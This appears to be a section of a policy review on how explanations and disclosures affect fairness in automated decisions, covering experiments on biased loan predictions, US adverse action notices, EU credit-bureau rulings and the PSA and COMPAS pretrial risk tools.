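Some participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. This helped them notice the unfairness when the feature was gender but not when it was the university. In both cases, the explanations made people more likely to agree with the biased predictions, so their decisions became less fair. Participants who saw that the AI marked women down, and thought this unfair, still tended to follow its predictions.

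The researchers then gave some participants more information between two rounds of decisions. They disclosed that the AI's predictions favoured men and, in some versions, how strongly each university was associated with women. When the bias came through the university, giving participants both facts, or part of this information with an explanation, helped them recognise the unfairness. These participants also predicted on-time repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. When the AI used gender directly, disclosure made little difference to perceptions, since many people had already noticed the unfairness.

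A bank that lists "address" among its features, or even publishes that feature's weight, is unlikely to alert anyone to ethnic bias. To do so, it would have to disclose the approval rate for each ethnic group and the link between address and ethnicity. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal covers the approval rates but not the link.

Chan's participants reacted more strongly to explicit evidence. They were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. Altiorem's summary gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people still did not change their decision.

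Goyal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Chan and of Schoeffer and colleagues, whose participants rejected the AI's advice more often after seeing evidence of race or gender. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Chan asked people to hand out money, so they could refuse to discriminate even if they believed the prediction. Goyal and colleagues asked people to predict repayment, and someone who thinks using gender is unfair might still believe it helps predict who pays late. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions, even once they could no longer use the model. On this evidence, showing decision-makers a sensitive feature does not reliably prevent unfair decisions.

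### Differences between domains

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States, randomly assigning each to one of four decisions: hiring, or setting health insurance premiums, prison sentences or mortgage rates. Participants rated how acceptable it was for a person or an automated system to make the decision. They significantly preferred a person in three of the four, mainly because people can use judgement and consider circumstances that do not appear in the data.

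Participants then chose between competing aims, such as fairness and accuracy. One hiring question offered a range from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that does not favour them but is highly incorrect. The question used hair colour in place of characteristics such as race, on which people may already hold firm views. In other questions, participants chose between privacy for the people whose records had trained the system and either fairness or protection against tampering.

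Preferences depended heavily on the decision. Participants weighed how serious the consequences were and how sensitive the information was, which broadly supports rating both. But they did not distinguish fairness from other aims as engineers do. Many treated an unfair result as inaccurate, and counted privacy risks and tampering as unfair. Someone who chooses "accuracy" in such a survey may therefore mean what a researcher would call fairness. The same confusion could have affected answers on the slider used by Nussberger and colleagues.

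*Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?* (Haider, Clifton and Yin, 2024) found less variation between settings. The researchers asked 213 people about one setting each: software that predicts which patients need intensive care, recognises the faces of medical staff, or detects fraudulent rent payments. They expected people to want the most dangerous kind of mistake to be equally common in every racial group.

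In one comparison, a hospital could choose between two models for sending patients to intensive care. The first would send 41% of white patients and 65% of non-white patients, and 35% of those sent in each group would not need it. The second would send 53% of each group, but 24% of the white patients sent and 45% of the non-white patients sent would not need it.

Participants could tell which mistakes were more serious in each setting, but their choices between models did not differ significantly across the three settings, except within some subgroups. The researchers found minimal evidence that perceived risk explained these choices. With about 71 people in each setting, the study could have missed modest differences. Even so, an institution cannot safely infer from its rating of the stakes which fairness measure the public would want it to publish.

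People's roles also affect what they want to know. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems and 56 policymakers. What people wanted to know varied across scenarios with different stakes. Only 28% of users said that current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The survey covered tools such as chatbots, so its percentages do not carry over to decisions about loans or jail. But the gap gives institutions a reason to test disclosures on the people their decisions affect, as well as on the staff who wrote them.

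### Reasons for automated public decisions

The largest of these experiments tested what an authority should tell people. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Everyone read about three decisions: whether an asylum seeker could move to a centre near his sister, whether a child would get a place at a bilingual nursery, and whether a student could join a master's course. Either an official or an automated system made the decision, and the authority gave one of five kinds of reason:

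- the outcome only
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for the decision
- the criteria, and how they led to the outcome in this case
- the criteria, and what would have changed the outcome

Participants generally rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones. Both seemed fairer with reasons specific to the case than with more abstract reasons or none. The improvement was greater for automated decisions, which narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it.

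The experiment had 408 to 436 people in each group, which makes it much stronger than the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, and the two studies' findings on explanations agree. The experiment supports the ICO's rule that an institution should always prepare a rationale. It also suggests that a public body gains little by publishing criteria and leaving people to apply them to their own case.

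However, Henning and Langenbach measured only perceived fairness. They wrote the reasons themselves, to suit either an official or a machine, rather than extracting them from a complex model. A real authority could attach a persuasive post hoc explanation to a wrong decision and get the same improvement in ratings. Better ratings are therefore a reason to give individual explanations, but weak evidence that those explanations are true.

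### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Kim's refusal had no consequences for the participants, and someone who has just lost a house purchase may want different information from someone reading about it for a few dollars. Vignettes can also direct attention to what the researchers want to study. When Nussberger and colleagues showed each person only one level of stakes instead of every version, the effect of stakes on the choice between accuracy and explanations halved. Chan's experiment used real loans, but the participants were not professional loan officers and their bonuses were small.

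Nearly all the participants came from online panels in the United States, Britain and Germany. Some samples matched the national population, but people who have been jailed awaiting trial or refused asylum are probably rare in all of them. Bosri and colleagues recruited members of the public because automated decisions may affect anyone, but did not know which of the four decisions their participants had faced.

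*What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) surveyed decision subjects, who strongly wanted to know why an employer had rejected them. Only 25% would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal explanation, but this does not necessarily mean that demand was low, because people may resent paying for something they think they are owed. One respondent who offered 10 dollars said that recruiters owe jobseekers the courtesy of a reply. Studies that ask how important explanations are can therefore reach very different results from studies that ask what people would pay for them.

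The experiments also rarely vary stakes and feature sensitivity together, as a test of the grid would require. Yurrita et al. varied the stakes but left gender and marital status out of the loan decision because the law protects them. Schoeffer et al. and Goyal et al. varied the features but kept the kind of decision the same. Bosri et al. gave each domain its own sensitive attribute, such as mental health for insurance and a criminal background for hiring, so a difference in results between insurance and hiring could come from the decision, the attribute or both.

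Researchers could test this directly by describing either a mortgage or a small overdraft, and a model that uses either payment history or health information. They could then measure which disclosures people want in each of the four cases, and whether those disclosures help them spot wrong decisions. Detecting a 0.2 standard deviation effect of stakes with 80% power would require about 780 people. Detecting that stakes change the effect of feature sensitivity by the same amount would require about 3,100, fewer than Henning and Langenbach recruited.

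## Credit decisions

A lender decides whether to lend, how much and at what price, and these decisions depend on one another. Suppose a lender loses $4,500 on average when a borrower defaults on a one-year loan and earns $500 in interest when she repays. It breaks even if the chance of repayment is 4,500 / (4,500 + 500), or 90%. If it charges $1,000 in interest, it breaks even at about 82%. It would therefore lend to an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying only at the higher price. A regulator who checks only refusals would miss a lender that approves everyone but charges one group more.

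Lenders also make decisions about existing borrowers, such as when to pass a late account to debt collectors. Colorado's Department of Law has included loan servicing and debt collection in its definition of financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### From a store card to a mortgage

American store cards charged an average of 31.3% interest in 2024, compared with 25.2% for general credit cards. The figures are from PolicyRisk's *CFPB Exposes Credit Card Tricks* (2026), a summary of a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator. Someone who can get only a store card and owes $600 on it for a year pays about $37 more interest than they would on a general card. Paying 7% instead of 6% on a $400,000 mortgage costs about $95,000 more over 30 years.

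A person refused a store card can usually pay another way, but a family refused a mortgage may lose the house they were trying to buy, because the seller will not wait while they try another lender.

The amount of money is an imperfect guide to the stakes of a credit decision. A first credit card creates the repayment history that a mortgage lender will look for years later, so being refused one at 20 can still matter at 30. The stakes also rise if every lender relies on the same credit bureau, just as they rise in recruitment when employers share screening software.

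### How the features change the sensitivity rating

The scores in this table are judgements on the same scale from 1 to 5 as the grid.

| Feature | Why a lender wants it | Why people may object | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of earlier loans | It records the applicant's own conduct | Newcomers have no record, and files contain errors | 1 |
| Income and employment | They show whether she can afford the loan | Career breaks can reveal sex or illness | 2 |
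| Rent payments | They resemble loan repayments | They can be a proxy | 2 |
| Address | It may predict default | It can be a proxy for ethnicity | 3 |
| Digital traces, such as the device she applied on | They are cheap to collect | They have little obvious connection with repayment | 3 |
| Bank transactions | They show spending and income in detail | They can reveal health, religion and politics | 4 |

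The scores for employment and rent could easily be too low. The Federal Reserve has warned that both can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refused borrower's rights also depend on how the lender got her rent history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied the report, so she knows where to go to correct a mistake.

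More intrusive data can also help an applicant. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, give the example of someone who applies for credit in a foreign country where she has no formal job or local record. A bank that knows nothing about her may refuse her or charge her more than her risk justifies. Her bank transactions could show that she always pays her bills. A lender could limit the intrusion by asking for transactions only from people it would otherwise refuse, but those applicants would have little choice about sharing them.

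Sensitivity ratings also change with policy. In October 2023 the CFPB and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement on how discrimination law applies when lenders consider immigration status. The CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) ended it, effective 12 January 2026. Noncitizens have the same reasons as before to object to being asked about their immigration status, but a lender that rates features by official guidance would now have less reason to mark it as sensitive.

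### The adverse action notice

American credit law has the oldest transparency rule in any of the four domains. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse action notice.

According to O'Shaughnessy, the regulation and its official commentary require the lender to give the principal reasons for this refusal, so citing its general policies is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and include every principal one. The lender does not have to explain how a factor affected the result. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law with slightly different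 requirements, sets a maximum of four.

A rejected applicant learns some of the reasons for the decision, but not the weights, the cut-off or what would have changed the outcome. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has urged Congress to require lenders to tell people when an AI model contributed to a refusal, and to give them a right to dispute it (NCLC, 2026).

Lawmakers had two aims in requiring lenders to give reasons. Applicants who know the reasons can correct errors or improve their credit, and the Senate argued in 1976 that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. An officer of one lender thinks the requirement does discourage discrimination, because developers have to ask whether they would be comfortable disclosing the variables they choose. Other analysts find that notices rarely help applicants to act. Both could be right, since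 a developer may drop an embarrassing variable even if no applicant reads the notice. But developers would not have that reason to drop a harmless-sounding proxy, such as time at the current address.

### One refusal worked through

Suppose an American applicant scores 201 with a lender whose cut-off is 210. The invented scorecard described earlier awards points for sex, which ECOA forbids, so this lender uses six other factors. The table shows her points and how far they fall short of three benchmarks.

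| Factor | Her points | Below the average of all applicants | Below the average of applicants just above the cut-off | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 28 | 14 | 5 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 32 | 2 | −1 | 13 |
| Income | 36 | 2 | −2 | 14 |

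The commentary to Regulation B suggests picking the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants, which makes her heavy use of credit the main reason. It also accepts comparing her with applicants at or just above the cut-off, which puts her short credit history first. A lender that measured from the maximum points for each factor would put her payment record first. The comparison with people just above the cut-off seems closest to her question, since they got the loan she did not. Measuring from the maximum tends to favour whichever factor carries the most points, whatever the applicant's circumstances.

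All three methods rank credit use first or second, so a notice with four reasons would include it. Suppose this reason is wrong. She owes $1,800 on a card with a $6,000 limit, but the card company never reported the limit, and the model substituted the highest balance she ever had, $2,000. She therefore appears to use 90% of her credit instead of 30%. If 30% earns 45 points, her correct score is 218 and she should have the loan.

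The notice states only that her balances are too high for her limits. She still has to get her credit file, find the missing limit and have it corrected. If the lender had given her only one reason, she would have looked in the wrong place under two of the three methods.

### Reasons from a complex model

A scorecard adds up points, so each factor has a separate effect. In a complex model, factors can interact, and then there may be no single correct way to divide the result among them.

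Suppose a model deducts 12 points only if an applicant has both a short credit history and high credit use, and separately deducts 8 points for a recent job change. For an applicant with all three, correcting one feature at a time restores 12 points for either the history or the credit use and 8 for the job change, so the job change ranks last. SHAP, a widely used method, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. It gives the history and the credit use 6 points each, so the job change ranks first. Both calculations are correct, but they give the applicant different main reasons.

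Other methods approximate the complex model with a simpler one and take the reasons from that, which risks the inaccuracy that the CFPB warned about in 2022. Regulation B does not prescribe a type of model, but O'Shaughnessy writes that it may lead lenders to prefer interpretable ones for their main decisions and that it has created a market for tools designed to satisfy it.

### The CFPB's current position

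The CFPB's 2022 circular stated that a lender could not use the complexity of its technology to excuse a poor notice. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulator's sample form when the listed reasons did not match the real ones. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), a law-firm commentary, described this as more of the regulator's "overt suspicion" of AI.

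The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because ECOA and Regulation B require it. However, lenders now have less certainty about whether a ticked box or an approximate explanation is enough.

One report suggests that the CFPB has reversed its position again. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a risk-management company, describes a Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026, that holds lenders using machine learning fully responsible for giving specific reasons. The circular's number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two. It is safer to treat the 2025 withdrawal as the current position.

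Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Regulation B had recognised it since 1977 under the name "effects test", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB's new rule removed the test and added that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). NCLC links the change to an April 2025 executive order telling agencies to stop using disparate impact. The CFPB (2026) presents the amendments as clarifying what the Act requires.

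The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May, arguing that the statute does allow such claims, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule. The two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

The change affects applicants to the lender that approved 72% of group A and 52% of group B because it used their addresses. An applicant from group B who is refused a credit card now has to show intentional discrimination under Regulation B. One who is refused a mortgage may also be able to rely on the Fair Housing Act, which the rule does not change and which forbids discrimination in home loans. The adverse action notice cannot help either applicant much, because it gives the reasons for her own refusal but not the lender's approval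 rates.

### When a score counts as a decision

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have settled many of a credit bureau's duties to the people it scores. The first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), from December 2023, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

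The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise a person could get no explanation from either company, since the lender does not know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau would not have to tell her.

Under this test, the bureau's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. One lender may refuse everyone below a certain score, while another may treat the score as one item in a thorough review. The score would then be a decision in the first case and probably not in the second, and the bureau may not know how each lender uses it.

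The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerned what the bureau must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of a negative score from Dun & Bradstreet. She later obtained a score showing very good credit standing, but the bureau cited trade secrecy and would not explain how it had produced the first one.

The court held that she was entitled to the relevant information about the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Bauer and colleagues read this as pointing to an explanation of the individual case, though they think the right could in principle extend to a model's learned parameters if these helped her understand and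 contest the result.

Trade secrets are no longer an absolute defence. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. This resembles Cofone and Strandburg's idea of disclosing details only to an overseer, but here a single refused customer can trigger the disclosure.

Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for human intervention if a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and borrowers can also request a review of the decision. The directive bars lenders from using special category data in these assessments. It does not cover mortgages, so some of the EU's most detailed rights to an explanation apply to smaller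 loans.

### Regulating the lender through simple explanations

A regulator may want to know whether a model treats groups fairly without understanding all of it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses this as a game between a regulator and a lender with different aims. The lender chooses the model. The regulator can either require one simple enough to understand completely, or allow a complex one and set limits on a simple description of it, which in the paper is a linear approximation using a few key variables.

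Requiring a simple model fully aligns the lender with the regulator but reduces accuracy. There is a proof that this can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. That usually means that they disagree a great deal, or that a simple model is almost as accurate as a complex one.

They tested the idea on credit bureau data, training a complex model with more than 500 features on more than 200,000 borrowers. The regulator in this test wanted to narrow the gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants.

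| What the regulator requires | Approval gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
| A simple model with a few variables | About 3.5 |
| A complex model, checked with a general explanation | 0.9 |
| A complex model, checked with an explanation aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

A general explanation uses the variables that best summarise the score, while a targeted one uses those most closely related to differences between groups. For example, if each late payment lowers the score by 5 points and the groups differ by 0.1 late payments on average, late payments create a gap of 0.5 points. If living in the south lowers the score by 2 points and the share of people living there differs by 50 percentage points, address creates a gap of 1 point. A general explanation might list late payments first, although address contributes twice as much to the gap between the groups.

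The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. This is evidence against Rudin's claim that simple models can usually match complex ones on data in tables, although the comparison used a linear regression with a few variables rather than the best interpretable method available. Lenders would have a reason to accept the targeted check because they could keep the more accurate model.

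Under this scheme, the regulator keeps the audit results, so a refused applicant learns nothing from them and still needs a notice. The scheme also depends on a regulator that wants to reduce the gap. The CFPB has little reason to run this kind of check because it no longer treats an unintended gap as a breach of ECOA.

### Advice on what to change

An explanation in the spirit of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might tell an applicant what would have got her the loan. The woman with 201 points could pay off part of her card balance within months, but she can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. Even if a model approves two groups at equal rates, refused applicants in one group could need to make much larger changes to be approved than those in the other.

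Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested this on five public datasets, with three types of model and three methods of generating advice. They produced 3,357 pieces of advice and measured how many of each applicant's features would have to change, and by how much. They held protected characteristics fixed, so the advice never told applicants to change their sex, for example.

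The type of model made no significant difference, but the method of generating advice did. The What-If method finds the most similar successful person and advises the applicant to match that person. It required significantly larger changes from disadvantaged groups. When a group has few successful members in the records, even the most similar one may be very different from the applicant. Another method, which searches for new combinations of features while weighing several aims, brought the difference in effort between groups close to zero.

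Making the model's decisions fairer did not reliably make its advice fairer. Giving more weight to under-approved groups during training increased the difference in effort. Duplicating or discarding training cases near the boundary between approval and refusal did better for both decisions and advice, though it could overshoot. In one model of Taiwanese credit data, it raised women's approval rate from 57% of men's to 114%.

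These results need caution because distance in a dataset does not measure effort. Paying off $1,200 counts the same whether or not an applicant has savings, so advice that looks equal may be much harder for the poorer applicant to follow. One dataset is used to predict income rather than repayment, and the German data include only 14 refused applicants from the disadvantaged group. The researchers also recorded a difference as zero whenever it favoured the disadvantaged group. This removes chance differences in only that direction, which makes the average burden look larger than it is.

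A lender that gives advice should test that advice separately from its credit decisions, measuring costs in money and time. It should also prefer advice that makes repayment more likely, such as reducing debt, to advice that only raises the credit score.

### Where credit belongs on the grid

Credit decisions vary in their ratings. The mortgage decision based on income, payment history and address keeps its rating of 4 for stakes and 3 for sensitivity. A store card decision based only on repayment history might rate 2 for stakes and 1 for sensitivity.

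| Change | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| The mortgage lender drops the address | Sensitivity falls from 3 to 2 |
| The mortgage lender adds bank transactions | Sensitivity rises from 3 to 4 |
| The store adds bank transactions | Sensitivity rises from 1 to 4 |
| Every store relies on the same bureau's score | Stakes rise from 2 to perhaps 3 |

Adding bank transactions raises the mortgage's product of stakes and sensitivity from 12 to 16, which is high enough for the strictest duties under either of the earlier cut-offs. The store card with transactions reaches only 8, although the store would learn as much about its customers' private lives as the mortgage lender would.

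These differences have little effect on the law on individual explanations. American lenders must give reasons for refusing a store card as well as a mortgage, and the Austrian customer won her right to an explanation in a dispute over €10 a month. This is sensible, because a missing credit limit can hurt either application, and giving reasons takes little work once the lender has a method for producing them. The ratings are more useful for deciding how closely to audit a lender. A regulator with a limited budget could run the targeted check first on mortgages and any product that uses bank transactions, and then on store cards scored on repayment history.

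## Bail and other pretrial decisions

When a court jails a defendant who would have returned for trial and committed no crime in the meantime, the defendant bears nearly all the harm from the mistake. A lender that turns away a good customer bears part of the harm itself, because it loses the interest the customer would have paid.

### Weighing two kinds of error

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges at a first hearing usually choose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise, and cash bail, which can keep him in jail if he cannot pay. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* that judges must by law balance the risk of a missed hearing or a new crime against the cost of incarceration.

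Bail has a stakes score of 5 because needless detention cannot be undone. A mistaken release mainly harms other people, such as the victim of a new assault, but needless detention may harm them too. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the American Bar Association has warned that locking up low-risk offenders with more dangerous ones may make them more likely to reoffend.

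If a defendant's chance of committing a violent offence is p, detention prevents an offence with probability p and is needless with probability 1 − p. For a judge who thinks one violent offence is as bad as ten needless detentions, detention is justified only if 10p is greater than 1 − p, so p must exceed about 9%. In Dane County, 109 of 1,891 first arrests, or about 6%, were followed by a new violent offence. At that rate, a judge would detain the average defendant only if they thought a violent offence was more than 16 times as bad as a needless detention. Unpaid bail probably kept some of these people in jail, so the underlying risk may be somewhat higher.

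No prediction can settle how to weigh the two errors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) is a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts that treats the choice of threshold as a value judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that strict and lenient judges may simply differ over which error they would rather make.

### One defendant and nine factors

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) makes separate predictions for a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it using about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The weights seem to come from a standard statistical model and to have been rounded to whole numbers.

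In this example, police have arrested a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has a pending drug possession charge and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a hearing eight months ago. The table shows his points under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means that the factor does not count towards that outcome.

| Factor | His answer | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
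|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | No | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
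| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

When researchers tested the PSA in Dane County, a local matrix turned these results into a recommendation. It recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or 6, so it would have recommended cash bail for this man. He is only just in that range, and a small change to his record would move him out of it.

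| Change to his record | Missed hearing | New arrest | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | Cash bail |
| He is 23 | 4 | 4 | Signature bond |
| He has no pending charge | 4 | 3 | Signature bond |
| He missed the hearing 25 months ago, not eight | 4 | 4 | Signature bond |

If a clerk enters the wrong year for the missed hearing, the defendant could therefore be denied release. *PSA Requirements* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022) requires every report to show the three scores and the defendant's result on each of the nine factors. With that report and the public points tables, his lawyer can find the mistake and show that it affected the scores.

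The weights do not explain why a score of 5 should mean cash bail. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each area has to develop its own matrix, and Dane County has since changed the one used here. A court that published the weights but not the matrix would leave out the step that most affects the defendant.

### What arrests measure

The PSA does not use race, geography or juvenile records, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Its factors still depend partly on what the police do. A pending charge, which no court has tested yet, adds 3 points to the score for a new arrest, more than any other answer, while a felony conviction on its own adds 1.

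Suppose two 21-year-old men carry drugs equally often, but police search people far more on one man's street. When police later arrest both men for shoplifting, only the man from that street has a pending charge. If their records otherwise match the worked example, he scores 5 for risk of a new arrest and the other man scores 3. Comparing the scores with later arrests would not expose the problem, because the heavily searched man is also more likely to be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that predict missed hearings, because missed hearings depend less on police resources.

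Using age indirectly brings in race, because Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants. Being 22 or younger adds 2 points to the risk score for a new arrest, the same as a previous sentence to incarceration.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies, which found pretrial tools generally about as accurate for one racial group as for another, though three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. Whether a tool is equally accurate across groups depends on the measure. Suppose police rearrest 20 of 100 released defendants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and a tool flags 20 people in group A and 40 in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged are rearrested, and the tool catches 60% of all rearrests. But it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 people in group A who are not rearrested (10%) and 16 of the 60 in group B (27%).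 Except in unusual cases, no tool can equalise all these measures when the groups' rearrest rates differ, and some of that difference may come from policing.

### COMPAS and secret weights

COMPAS began as a tool for prison and probation staff, who used it to place offenders and plan their treatment. Its developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, treats the weights as a trade secret.

| | PSA | COMPAS |
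|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Nine factors | More than 130 |
| Sources | Age, current charge and adult criminal record | Criminal file, including juvenile arrests, and an interview |
| Weights | Public | Secret |
| Results | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a violence flag | Three scores from 1 to 10 |

Outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it mostly adds up weighted answers, as the PSA does. There is little sign that COMPAS's extra questions make it much more accurate. A review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found that they would rank a defendant who went on to fail above one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools that each area has validated on its own defendants.

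The best-known legal challenge to the secrecy concerned a prison sentence, not bail. Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the tool, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

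The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he had the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers in it, such as his 12 earlier arrests. The trial judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. But the court set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or let it determine whether he can live safely under supervision. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn judges that:

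- the company keeps the weights secret
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- its accuracy needs constant monitoring as populations change

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Being able to check the answers is useful, but Loomis still could not tell whether six arrests instead of 12 would have lowered his score. The warnings have a similar gap, because a judge who reads them knows to be careful with a score of 8 but not whether it should be a 6 or a 9. The ruling also does not settle what courts owe defendants before trial. The court noted that due process varies with the type of decision, and an unconvicted defendant arguably has a stronger claim to see the calculation.

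### Idaho's disclosure law

Idaho, by contrast, passed a law in 2019 that opens everything a developer used to build or validate a pretrial tool to "public inspection, auditing, and testing" (the statute is reproduced on FindLaw). Defendants can review all the calculations and data behind their own scores, and developers cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), published by the American privacy group EPIC, describes it as the first such state law.

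The original bill would also have banned any tool that was not "free from bias". According to O'Shaughnessy, a computer science professor told legislators that definitions of fairness conflict, and other witnesses asked who would assess the tools and who would pay. The bill narrowly got through committee. After its sponsors dropped the ban, it passed almost unanimously, because legislators who disagreed about whether the tools were biased could still agree to let outsiders examine them.

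That compromise left defence lawyers, researchers and campaigners to find any bias themselves. By 2023 O'Shaughnessy could find little measurable effect, and the state's largest county was still using a simple questionnaire. The Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re* (2024) then added a check that does not rely on outsiders. From January 2025, courts may consider only approved pretrial tools. The first two are the PSA and a tool from Virginia, and courts can keep using them only if they are validated locally at least every five years. This complements the earlier compromise, because a public points table shows what a tool counts but not how well it predicts in Idaho.

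### How often judges override the score

Judges can ignore any of these tools. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in a working court, researchers calculated PSA results for the 1,891 first arrests in Dane County and gave them to the judge in 948 randomly chosen cases. The judge followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA made no significant difference to how often he wrongly predicted reoffending or wrongly ruled it out, whatever the defendant's sex or race.

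Even the 70% may overstate the tool's influence. Across the trial, defendants received signature bonds in about 75% of cases. If the PSA had recommended them equally often and the judge had ignored it, the judge's decisions would still have matched its recommendations about 62% of the time by chance.

A later analysis of the same trial suggests that overriding the PSA was not necessarily a mistake. It found that the PSA's recommendations contained more errors than the judge's unaided decisions and called for cash bail when it was unnecessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the data to look for better rules, and found that the PSA could safely flag fewer people for violence if policymakers gave fairly little weight to the harm of a violent offence. If policymakers gave that harm a lot of weight, the researchers could not find a safe improvement on the existing rule.

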